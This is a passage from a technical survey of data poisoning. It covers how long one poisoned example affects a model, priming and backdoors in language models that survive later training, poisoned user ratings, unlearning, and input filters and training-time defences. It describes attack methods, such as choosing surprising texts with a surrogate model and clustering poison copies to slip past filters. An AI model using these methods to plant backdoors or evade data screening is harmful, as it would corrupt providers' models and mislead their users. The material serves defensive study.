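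Bordt and colleagues also calculated how much of an update weight decay leaves in place. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting, the share of an update from step $t_1$ that directly remains at step $t_2$ is

$$\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

In their experiments, the model forgot even faster than this. They estimate by this measure that Llama 3 405B, a very large language model, has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

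Fine-tuning is too short for weight decay to undo much of an update. At a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight-decay setting of 0.1, weight decay would take about 920,000 steps to shrink an update to 1% of its size. In a 300-step job, it would shrink the update by only 0.15%.

Early tests can also mislead about how long an effect will last. *FOREVER* (2026) reports that a small language model lost its skill at earlier tasks about seven times faster at first than later. In *Hubble* (2025), models' memory of passages inserted 256 times peaked when the insertions ended and then decayed. Extending a straight line from the first few hundred steps would therefore greatly underestimate how long the effect lasts.

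The evidence is mixed on whether networks forget mislabelled examples faster than others. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), Maini and colleagues found in 2022 that networks quickly forgot mislabelled examples during later fine-tuning but were slow to forget merely unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues, however, found that hard examples, on which a fully trained model has a high loss, left traces for longer than easy ones.

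Both results can be right, because a network may stop giving the wrong label long before the example stops having any effect on it.

### One new text in a language model

The most detailed study of what a single new text does to a language model is Google DeepMind's *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 1,320 short texts, each with one of 12 keywords (colours, places, jobs or foods). The texts ranged from plain facts through tall stories and falsehoods to words in random order. The researchers trained a model on each text separately, so every set-up took 1,320 experiments.

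One text, about hurricanes, ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also began to use "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water. Sun and colleagues call this spread to other subjects priming, and measure it with a score:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over prompts } x \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid x)}$$

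The prompts are unfinished sentences on the same theme as the keyword, such as "The color of the sand typically is". A score of 1 means training on the text made no difference. The model's answer can stay the same even when the score is high. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the model will still almost never produce the word. In many of the tests, however, the keyword displaced answers the model had previously given with high confidence. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as prompts about countries after training on a text about a colour.

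Sun and colleagues could predict priming before training. The best of their eight predictors was the probability the model assigned to the keyword where it appeared in the text. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about $10^{-3}$, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and for both instruction tuning and further training on Wikipedia. An attacker with a suitable surrogate model could therefore sort candidate texts without training on any of them.

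The size of the residual can't explain the threshold by itself, because with cross-entropy a keyword at 10% probability leaves a residual of 0.9, and one at 0.001% leaves almost 1. Sun and colleagues tested whether priming simply follows from memorising the text. Priming and memorisation rose together over the first five steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

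Sun and colleagues put each text into 20 consecutive batches during instruction tuning, or 40 during training on Wikipedia. Each batch held only eight examples, so the text made up an eighth of the data while it was present. Its shares of the batch averages add up to 2.5 over 20 batches and 5 over 40. In the job used as an illustration earlier, with 5,000 examples, batches of 50 and three epochs, one example's shares add up to 0.06. By this rough measure, Sun and colleagues' texts got about 40 to 80 times as much weight.

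They also spread the showings out, inserting the text once every $K$ batches, with $K$ between 1 and 50. The link between keyword probability and priming remained. With one showing every 20 batches, three showings were enough for it to appear. The model trained on other data in between, so the effect doesn't need consecutive repetitions. But this doesn't establish how long the effect of a single showing lasts, because each later showing can restore what the model lost after the previous one.

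Sun and colleagues tested the models when learning had finished and did not measure how the effect decayed during later training. Their study is good evidence that the effect of one text can spread to other subjects when a model sees the text several times in quick succession, but it gives no evidence that the spread is permanent.

Two methods reduced priming by 50% to 95%. One rewrites the text to make the keyword less surprising. For example, the new version describes a ripe banana as bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama.

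The researchers discovered the other remedy by accident, while testing which weight changes mattered. They compared the weights before and after training and undid the largest 8% of the changes. The priming score fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, roughly 70% in Gemma and roughly 50% in Llama. Undoing the largest 4% in PaLM 2 helped only mildly.

Both remedies would help a provider who wants to stop a new fact from affecting unrelated answers. But the model still learned the text in both cases, so they might do little against an attacker who targets the exact sentence he submitted.

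### Poison that survives later training

Attacks with many poison examples can outlast some clean training. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule.

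Commercial language models go through several more kinds of training between pretraining and release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that were pretrained on data containing 0.1% poison and then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, the backdoor survived all three stages, although poison written in a different way planted a much weaker one. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the attacker's output, and after pretraining their average benchmark scores were within one percentage point of clean models' scores.

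As with the linear model trained only on $(1, 0)$, the clean data did little to weaken the network's response to the trigger. But 0.1% of a training corpus is far more text than one example, so the result shows only that a backdoor lasts once it is firmly established.

Clean data can help an attack when it is mixed with the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some sets of poison examples failed to plant a backdoor by themselves but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model apparently learned from the clean examples that it should behave differently in response to the trigger, not the task or the format. A provider therefore can't assume that more clean data always weakens poison. However, the examples were mixed within one training run, so the result doesn't show that clean data added later would strengthen an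 existing backdoor.

### Lasting changes from one user's ratings

Hillel and colleagues describe the changes that one user can make through votes as "persistent", but their user voted more than once. In their simulated attack, the user asks a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one when it appears. The provider later trains on these votes along with everyone else's.

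The main experiments used 200 poisoned ratings in a set of 2,000, on an open model with 7 billion weights. Before training on the ratings, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question in his prompts. For false financial news, the effect became statistically significant with 100 poisoned ratings. When the other ratings outnumbered the poisoned ones by a hundred to one, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

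Answers to open questions were harder to change. With datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and the news. Even 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of its solutions after training on the standard 200 ratings, perhaps because it could already write such code and the training only made it more likely to.

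Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings don't cancel the poisoned ones because they mostly push the weights in unrelated directions. That is plausible for an animal nobody else asks about, but on a live service many people might ask about a stock-market crash and vote against the false report. The experiments also ended after the round of training that contained the poison, so they didn't test whether the false belief would survive the next round of clean ratings. "Persistent" here means that the belief showed up later in answers to ordinary questions, without the attacker's prompt.

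### Removing the effect on purpose

A provider who identifies the poison example can delete it and train again from the beginning. The resulting model is the same as if the example had never been used, apart from the usual random variation between runs, but retraining a large model is expensive. Machine unlearning methods are designed to get the same result without full retraining.

Subtracting the poison update doesn't properly undo the poisoning if training has continued since. In the linear model, the poison update changed the weights by $(-0.2, -0.4)$, and after later training on $(1, 0)$ the weights are $(1, -0.4)$. Subtracting the poison update then gives $(1.2, 0)$, which corrects the second weight but makes the first wrong, because later training had already corrected it.

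Methods for removing the effect of poisoned examples have had mixed results on real networks. *MUBox* (2025) reports tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose owner already knew which examples were poisoned. The methods' success varied with the type of attack and its setting. When the number of pictures with flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy. The tests didn't measure how hard it would be to remove the effect of one example, which should need a much smaller correction.

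Finding the example is probably harder. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if some of the poison remains in the dataset undetected, because the new model learns the backdoor again. Their method removes a backdoor from a trained model using only part of the poison, and lowers accuracy by an average of 1.41 percentage points, compared with 5.68 for the method they started from. When an attack uses a single example, the provider can't find only part of the poison.

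Attackers can also try to slow the removal of their examples. Some unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee take longer on some data than on others. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit examples chosen to be slow to remove and then ask the provider to delete them. This raises the provider's costs but doesn't prevent the removal. A provider can also go back to an earlier model if it has kept one, so an effect is much more likely to go unnoticed than to be impossible to reverse.

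### What would justify "permanently"

To show that an effect survives in the weights, researchers would need pairs of models that differ only in whether they trained on the mislabelled example. They would then train both models in each pair on the same later data and check each model's decision on the target at regular intervals. They would need many pairs with different random seeds to allow for chance errors.

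The fair choice of later training data is the mixture that the service really receives, because this choice could decide the result. Leaving out everything similar to the target would almost guarantee persistence, as it did with $(1, 0)$, and including the target with its correct label would almost guarantee recovery. The effect could reasonably be called persistent over the amount of training tested if the share of wrong decisions levelled off well above the rate in the clean models and stayed there for many times as long as the initial decline took.

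No finite experiment can show that the effect of one example lasts forever, because a very slow decline looks flat. A proof could, but it would need a condition on all future data, such as that no later example ever changes the weights the poison changed. An attacker on a shared service can't guarantee this because they don't control what other people submit.

The test is simpler for an example that stays in the dataset. Researchers would retrain the model from scratch as honest data accumulate, switch to a new architecture at some point, and record how often the model still gets the target wrong. None of the studies described here ran either test with one mislabelled example and a chosen target. Even a good result from the first test would usually support only the claim that the effect lasts until the provider replaces the base model.

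## What input validation stops and what it misses

Input validation is the set of checks that a service runs on submitted examples before training the main model, so a damaging example that it rejects has no effect on that model. A check may involve fitting a temporary model, but clipping gradients during the main model's training and testing the finished model are separate defences.

### Format, range and size

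A format check confirms that a submission has the required format, such as a picture of the right dimensions or a label from the fixed list. It takes almost no compute and rarely rejects honest data. If the inputs are raw word counts, the check would reject the random-direction poison of Peinemann and colleagues, because that poison contains negative numbers and word counts cannot be negative.

A range check matters most for regression, where labels are open-ended. In Hoang's attack on linear regression, adding the input $(1, 0)$ with the label −201 changed the model's output on all 100 honest examples from 1 to −1. If the service accepts only labels between −1 and 1, the most harmful label the attacker can give that input is −1. The best-fitting first weight is then $99/101$, so the output on the honest examples falls from 1 to 0.98.

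Size limits do the same job for inputs. In the earlier linear example, one training step on $(3, 6)$ with the wrong label −1 moved the output on the probe $(1, 1)$ from 1 to −2.6. The norm of $(3, 6)$ is $\sqrt{45}$, or about 6.7. If the service scales every input with a norm above $\sqrt{5}$ down to that norm, $(3, 6)$ becomes $(1, 2)$, the residual falls from 4 to 2, and the output on the probe falls only to 0.4.

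The wrong label still has an effect, but a bounded one. For a linear model whose inputs have a norm of at most $R$, the one-step formula gives

$$|\Delta f(x)| \le \eta\,|r|\,\|x\|\,R$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r$ the residual. With labels of +1 or −1, the most harmful input of norm $\sqrt{5}$ turns out to be $(2, 1)$ labelled −1, which lowers the probe's output by 0.9, to 0.1. No example within the limit can reverse this decision in one step. A second step on the same example would take the probe to −0.35, though, so the limit bounds each step and not the total.

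The service could reject long inputs instead of shrinking them. The probe would then stay at 1, but honest contributors would have their long inputs rejected too. In a deep network, either rule gives less certain protection, because an example's effect depends on the length of its gradient, which the input's norm controls only indirectly.

Rejecting any example longer than the longest honest one would stop the very long poison that the one-example theorem needs in the worst case. But on three of their seven datasets, Peinemann and colleagues needed only poison within that limit, which a size check can't reject without also rejecting honest examples of the same length. They expect the problem to be worse for text and video, though they haven't tested this, because so many different inputs look reasonable there that an attacker may find a random direction that ordinary outlier detection accepts.

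Short poison is also enough when the attacker knows a direction in which honest data never vary, such as a pixel that is always black or an attribute that never changes. Tests on ordinary data can't reveal such an attack on a linear model. Peinemann and colleagues confirmed this by adding a feature that was zero in every honest example. However, a simple check before training would have caught the poison by rejecting any example with a non-zero value in a feature that had always been zero.

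This check covers only directions that line up with a single feature. If two features are always equal in honest data, an example in which they differ also points in an unused direction, but the check misses it because each value is normal on its own. The check also rejects some honest examples, such as the first email to mention a new product.

### Duplicates

An example that appears twice in the training data gets twice the weight. Removing duplicates stops an attacker from making up for a weak example by sending it many times, at least if the copies are identical, but it doesn't stop an attacker who sends only one copy.

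If an attacker submits a mislabelled copy of an input that the dataset already contains with the right label, the service can detect the conflict. With only two copies, though, it can't determine which label is wrong.

Deleting every duplicate would be a mistake in a spam filter, where thousands of honest people may report the same message. Counting only one report of a message from each account keeps the honest reports and limits an attacker to as many reports of that message as he has accounts.

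### Whether the label fits the input

The most direct way to check for a mislabelled example is to compare its label with those of similar inputs. Deep k-NN finds the example's $k$ nearest neighbours, using the features that a network computes from each picture, and flags the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, warn that the method loses its advantage when attackers manipulate the labels, because it relies on the labels of the whole training set. This is a serious problem when thousands of labels are wrong, but a single wrong label leaves the neighbours' labels intact, so the method should flag a mislabelled photograph among many similar, correctly labelled ones.

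A service that already has a working model can compare the submitted label with that model's prediction. It might, for instance, reject every example whose label has a predicted probability below 5%. If the model gives the attacker's target a 99% probability of being spam, the service would reject a copy labelled "not spam". It would still accept a wrong label on an ambiguous input, where the model gives both labels a probability of at least 5%.

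The same rule also rejects honest corrections. If the model confidently classifies a new kind of spam as legitimate mail, training on users' reports would help correct the error, but the service would reject those reports because they disagree with the model.

In regression, a service can check the size of each example's error instead. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes Trim, then the leading method. Trim fits a model to part of the data, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model on those and repeats until the selection stops changing. In the example with the label −201, the poisoned fit misses each honest label by 2 and the poison's label by 200. Dropping the example with the largest error therefore removes the poison, and the next fit outputs 1 on the honest data again.

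Trim works so well here because the poisoned model fits the poisoned data badly. A flexible network trained for many epochs may fit the mislabelled example perfectly, leaving no error to detect. It is safer to check the example with a model that has never trained on it.

### Sphere and slab filters

Distance filters compare each submission with what is typical for its label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two of them for problems with two classes. Let $\mu_y$ be the average of the inputs labelled $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ the average of the other class. The filters keep an example $(x, y)$ if

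$$\text{sphere: } \|x - \mu_y\| \le r_y \qquad\qquad \text{slab: } |\langle x - \mu_y,\; \mu_y - \mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y$$

where the service chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$, for instance so that the filters remove a fixed share of the data. The sphere filter limits an example's distance from the centre of its class in every direction. The slab filter considers only the direction from one class centre to the other, where a wrong label makes the most difference.

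For example, let the centres be $(2, 0)$ for the label +1 and $(-2, 0)$ for −1, with $r_y = 2.5$ and $s_y = 8$. The input $(0.3, 0)$ with the wrong label −1 lies 2.3 from the centre of class −1, so it passes the sphere filter. Its slab score is $2.3 \times 4 = 9.2$, so the slab filter removes it. The input $(2, 3)$ labelled +1 has a slab score of zero but lies 3 from its centre, so only the sphere filter removes it.

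Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filters the true class centres, which no real service knows. On handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish, none of their attacks then raised a support vector machine's error rate above 4%, even when they added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. Under some approximations, they calculated that the worst possible attack would reach 7% on the digits and 10% on the photographs. One of their attacks, which flipped the labels of clean examples and used only those that passed the filters, did much less damage than the attack in which they chose the inputs freely.

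The filters did far worse on text. On 25,000 IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though every poison review had to consist of valid word counts and pass both filters. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. This gives an attacker many ways to change an example without moving it far from its class. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* later dismissed both filters because of this failure, which seems too harsh given how well they did on images.

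A real service has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated them this way, an attacker with 30% poison could drag the centres towards his own examples and raise the error rate on the digits to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the digits and the dog and fish photographs were still safe.

In a class of 500, one example of normal size moves the centre (the class average) by only about 1/500 of its distance from the centre, but an enormous example can move it much further. If 99 clean examples lie within a distance of 1 from their centre and an attacker adds one at a distance of 1,000, the centre moves by 10, and a sphere filter with a fixed radius of 1 then rejects all 99 clean examples along with the poisoned one. The service should therefore apply its size limit before it computes the centres, or compute them from data that outsiders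 can't change.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studied a defender who builds a filter on a clean starting set and applies a norm limit to every later submission. For some combinations of threshold and target weights, no number of poison examples can then move the model to the attacker's target weights. This is a much stronger guarantee than a detection rate, but it depends on the starting set being clean.

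### How coordinated poison defeated the early filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) responded to their own earlier work with attacks designed to pass five filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters. A third removes examples on which a model has a high loss, and a fourth removes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The fifth removes examples that combine features in ways honest data don't, so it covers cases like the two features that are always equal. Each filter removed 5% of the examples in every class.

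With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, even against whichever single filter limited the damage most. Older attacks that were not designed to evade the filters failed against them. The digits were again hard to attack, and the error rate hardly rose.

The attacks placed many copies of the poison at just a few points. This defeats a nearest-neighbour filter, because each copy's nearest neighbours are other copies. Koh and colleagues also chose points that the poisoned model would fit well, so the loss filter caught little. Of the five filters, the distance limit mattered most, since without it the attacker could have changed the model as much as he liked. The nearest-neighbour filter and the filter for unused combinations added almost nothing.

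Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and had 124 poison examples, 3% of the 4,137 Enron emails. An attacker with one example can't surround it with copies, and a nearest-neighbour filter is good at finding a lone poison example far from all honest data. These results show that the early filters fail against a coordinated attack, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a single mislabelled example would get past them.

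### Screening for harmful content

Services that fine-tune language models also screen uploaded text for content that breaks their rules. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service with GPT models from 2023 and 2024 and found its screening incomplete.

Even a perfect content screen would miss most mislabelled examples, because it checks for harmful content rather than incorrect labels. A photograph of a bungalow labelled "block of flats" contains nothing objectionable, and neither does an ordinary advertisement labelled "not spam".

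### Filters published in 2026

Recent filters find a much larger share of the poison than their predecessors, mostly by using what poison examples have in common.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a small set of poison examples can change a model only if they push training in the same direction, and that this leaves a pattern in the data. Its filter works on pictures with captions or other text. It measures, among other things, how often a phrase recurs across the dataset and whether a caption resembles those of similar pictures. It then ranks all examples by each measure and looks for those near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. It failed against some attacks adapted to it, and it also removed data from collections that contained no poison.

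TraceGuard looks partly for phrases repeated across poison examples, and that signal would be missing if there were only one. Comparing captions of similar pictures would still work, because it is another way to check whether the label fits the input.

A high detection rate can also be of little use if the attack needs only the few examples the filter misses. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested a filter on recordings of spoken commands. In most cases it removed over 98% of the poison, and it never removed more than 8% of the good recordings. But a few dozen poison recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate, and in one test the filter removed 99% of the poison and still left 54 poison recordings.

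SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on a few examples that an expert has inspected. In the standard version there are 22 of them, two clean pictures from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed poison pictures. A network trained on another dataset turns every picture into a list of numbers, placing similar pictures close together. For each remaining training picture $i$, SAGE then computes

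$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

where the sums run over the 22 inspected pictures, $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity between two pictures, and $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean. The constant $\tau$ sets how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes the picture if the score is at least 0.5.

Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poison pictures and 0.6 to all the clean ones. Its score is about 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poison pictures is 0.7 instead, the score is 0.27 and the picture stays. Because the clean pictures outnumber the poison ones ten to one, SAGE removes a picture only if it is clearly more similar to the poison pictures than to the clean ones.

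Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three attacks that leave labels correct and aim at a single target, with 500 poison pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of them on average. It removed 769 to 995 pictures in all, of which 35% to 51% were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. The model's accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points, with the largest drop when the network was trained from scratch.

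An older method, EPIC, removed more than 19,000 pictures in the from-scratch tests to achieve similar protection. Deep k-NN removed between 205 and 406, far fewer than SAGE, but found at most 219 of the 500 poison pictures.

SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet it found 126 of 250 poison pictures, which still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. When the clean pictures in the inspected set came from random classes instead of two from each class, it wrongly removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 of them.

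SAGE also relies on the undiscovered poison resembling the confirmed poison. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poison examples more varied, but they did not test such an attack. If an attack uses only one poison example, a service that has confirmed it can delete it and has no others to find. A service that hasn't confirmed it has no poison to compare it with, except perhaps some from an earlier attack of the same kind.

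Filters that rely on trusted examples are vulnerable to a single bad one. Han and colleagues review earlier work in which a detector that learns from 100 supposedly clean pictures did worse than random guessing when one of them was poisoned. An attacker may therefore do more damage by getting one example into the trusted set than by getting it into the training set.

### One poison example among 100,000

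Suppose that a service receives 100,000 submissions, of which one is poison, and that its filter catches 95% of poison and wrongly flags 1% of honest examples. The filter will probably catch the poison, but it will also flag about 1,000 honest examples, so the chance that any given flagged example is the poison is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 99{,}999} \approx 0.1\%$$

The same filter looks far better in a typical benchmark, where 1% of the data is poison.

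| Poison among 100,000 submissions | Poison flagged (average) | Honest examples flagged | Share of flags that are poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The assumed rates are close to SAGE's results on CIFAR-10, where it flagged roughly 0.6% to 1% of the clean pictures. About half of its flags were correct because one picture in a hundred was poison. If only one picture in 50,000 were poison, the same rates would produce about 300 to 500 false alarms.

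The harm from false alarms depends on what the service does with the flagged examples. Discarding all 1,000 loses only 1% of the honest data, which many services could accept. Checking them by hand at a minute each would take about 17 hours and might weaken the defence. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned examples that had altered features but correct labels. If reviewers put back every example that looks fine to them, a 95% detection rate falls to about 13%. They would do much better at spotting obviously wrong labels.

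The 5% of poison that gets through also matters more when one example is enough. An attack that needs hundreds of examples may fail once the filter has removed most of them, as on Tiny ImageNet, but an attacker who needs only one can try again with a different example. With $m$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^m$, which exceeds one half at 14 attempts and 90% at 45. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a filter that catches one example tends to catch others like it, and a service that links the submissions to one account could block that account. An attack that takes 14 tries also requires more than a single submission, even though only one example has to pass.

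### Correct labels and rare inputs

Correctly labelled poison passes many checks with no extra work by the attacker. The poison photograph used by Shafahi and colleagues looks like a dog and has the label "dog", so a human reviewer would approve it. It also contains only normal pixel values and has no duplicate in the dataset.

The correctly labelled poison picture works because the frozen network gives it nearly the same features as the target fish. Its nearest neighbours in feature space are therefore probably fish, whose labels disagree with its own. A service that runs Deep k-NN on the same frozen network might well catch it. Deep k-NN's modest results in Han and colleagues' tests are a reason for caution, but those attacks spread their effect over 500 pictures, so each picture could stay closer to its own class than a lone poison picture can.

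Rare honest examples cause the opposite problem, because they look suspicious but are harmless. Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard to flag an example only when several rankings agree, partly because unusual but honest examples can get extreme values on any one ranking. A filter with a low overall false-alarm rate can still flag most of these rare examples. Suppose 500 of 100,000 submissions are photographs of houseboats, and the filter flags all of them along with 500 other honest examples. It still flags only 1% of the honest data. Even if the model then gets every houseboat wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, provided houseboats are equally rare in the test data.

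A wrong label is also hardest to catch on a rare input, because few similar inputs have labels that could contradict it and the current model probably can't predict the right label with confidence. Rejecting every unusual input would keep the model from learning about new things such as houseboats, but if the service accepts them all, the attacker's label may be the only one the model sees for that kind of input. A service could hold such submissions back until a second, unconnected person labels a similar input the same way. That would stop an attacker who has only one account, but the model would learn more slowly about anything new.

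## Limits on one example's influence during training and release

If a poisoned example passes validation, the service can still limit its effect on the model. Some limits apply to every example during training, so nobody has to identify the poisoned one, but they also reduce the effect of legitimate examples. The service can then check the model for damage before release, or trace a wrong answer to its cause afterwards.

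### Clipping each example's gradient

Per-example gradient clipping computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch and shortens any that exceeds a maximum length $C$:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

Clipping limits the norm of each example's gradient to $C$ without changing its direction. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and a batch size of $B$, one example can then move the weights by at most $\eta C/B$ in one step.

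In the earlier linear model with weights $(1, 0)$, one step on $(3, 6)$ with the wrong label −1 moved the output on the probe $(1, 1)$ from 1 to −2.6. The gradient in that step was $(12, 24)$, with a length of about 26.8. Clipping with $C = \sqrt{5}$ shortens it to $(1, 2)$, so the probe's output falls only to 0.7. The smaller input $(1, 2)$ with the same label has the gradient $(2, 4)$, which clipping also shortens to $(1, 2)$. With clipping, the larger input therefore does no more damage than the smaller one in the first step.

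One example's effects can still add up over repeated steps. If the service trains on $(1, 2)$ alone, the probe's output falls to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and then −0.05, so the fourth step reverses the decision. An example that takes part in $T$ steps can directly move the weights by up to $T\eta C/B$ in total. Its full influence can exceed this, because each change to the weights also changes the honest examples' gradients in later steps.

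In principle, a service could calculate the worst case for a whole training run by tracking how far the weights might have moved after each step. However, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that an existing method of this kind gives useless bounds after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

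Clipping also does little against a gradient of ordinary length that changes the model in the way an attacker wants. The poison photograph made by Shafahi and colleagues had nearly the same features as the target fish, so its gradient in the last layer was probably about as long as the gradient from any fish photograph labelled "dog". A limit low enough to weaken the poison's effect would also weaken the effect of legitimate examples that the model gets wrong, which are the ones it has most to learn from.

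Many training programs clip the batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient, to keep training stable. This doesn't protect against a single bad example, because one very large gradient can still dominate the average, and clipping the average only shortens it without changing its direction.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to training so that one example can have only a limited effect on the final model. Researchers developed it to protect people whose data are in a dataset, but the same definition limits poisoning. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one added or removed example, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

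$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.72. If clean training produces a model that misclassifies the target in 1% of runs, one poisoned example can raise that to at most 2.7%, no matter what it contains or how much the attacker knows.

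The protection is weaker for uncertain targets. If clean models misjudge the target in 20% of runs, the limit is 54%, so the attack could succeed more than half the time. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, or that the one model the service trains will be unaffected.

The limit weakens quickly as the number of changes grows. For $k$ examples, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this is about 22,000 for ten examples, which gives no meaningful protection. Changing the label on an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so a hired labeller who changes a single label gets a factor of up to $e^2$, or about 7.4. The values of $\varepsilon$ also add up if the service keeps updating the same weights and uses the example in each round.

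The usual method clips each gradient to length at most $C$, adds up the batch and adds Gaussian noise to each entry of the sum, which gives a small positive $\delta$ instead of zero. If the model has a million weights and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of $C$, the noise has a total length of about $1{,}000C$, while 50 clipped gradients add up to at most $50C$. Much of the noise averages out over many steps, and larger batches help, but the model usually needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

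Limiting every example's influence reduces accuracy most on rare inputs, because the limit applies to correct labels as well as wrong ones. Networks can learn a rare case, such as a houseboat, from one or two correctly labelled photographs, and the limit prevents that. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, make this objection to defences with mathematical guarantees in general. They cite earlier work in which such defences caused up to ten times as many errors on clean data.

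### Separate models that vote

A service can also restrict each example to a small part of the system. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into $k$ parts, trained a separate network on each part and combined the networks' predictions by voting. They assigned each example to a part using a hash function, which computes a number from the example's own content. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values. Adding an example therefore can't move any other example to a different part, and it affects the training of only one network. Training on the same data must also produce the same network every time, so they sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds.

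Suppose that 30 of 50 models vote "spam" and 20 vote "not spam". At worst, a poison example completely controls the one model it reaches, and the vote becomes 29–21. A 26–24 vote can become a 25–25 tie, and Levine and Feizi's tie-break then picks the class with the lower number. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the result is certain to survive any

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

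added or removed examples. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. For the 30–20 vote, $\rho$ is 5 if the winner also wins ties and 4 if it doesn't. For the 26–24 vote, it is 1 or 0.

This certificate doesn't depend on the size of the input, its label or what the attacker knows. It also holds when the dataset already contains poison, because it covers removals as well as additions. If $\rho$ is at least 1 for a message, removing any single submission would not have changed the winner of the vote. The guarantee extends to backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger doesn't already cause models trained on clean data to misclassify inputs.

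The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each network trains on only a fraction of the data. The table's last column gives the number of changes at which half of all test images still have a correct and certified answer.

| Dataset | Changes covered | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | added or removed examples | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
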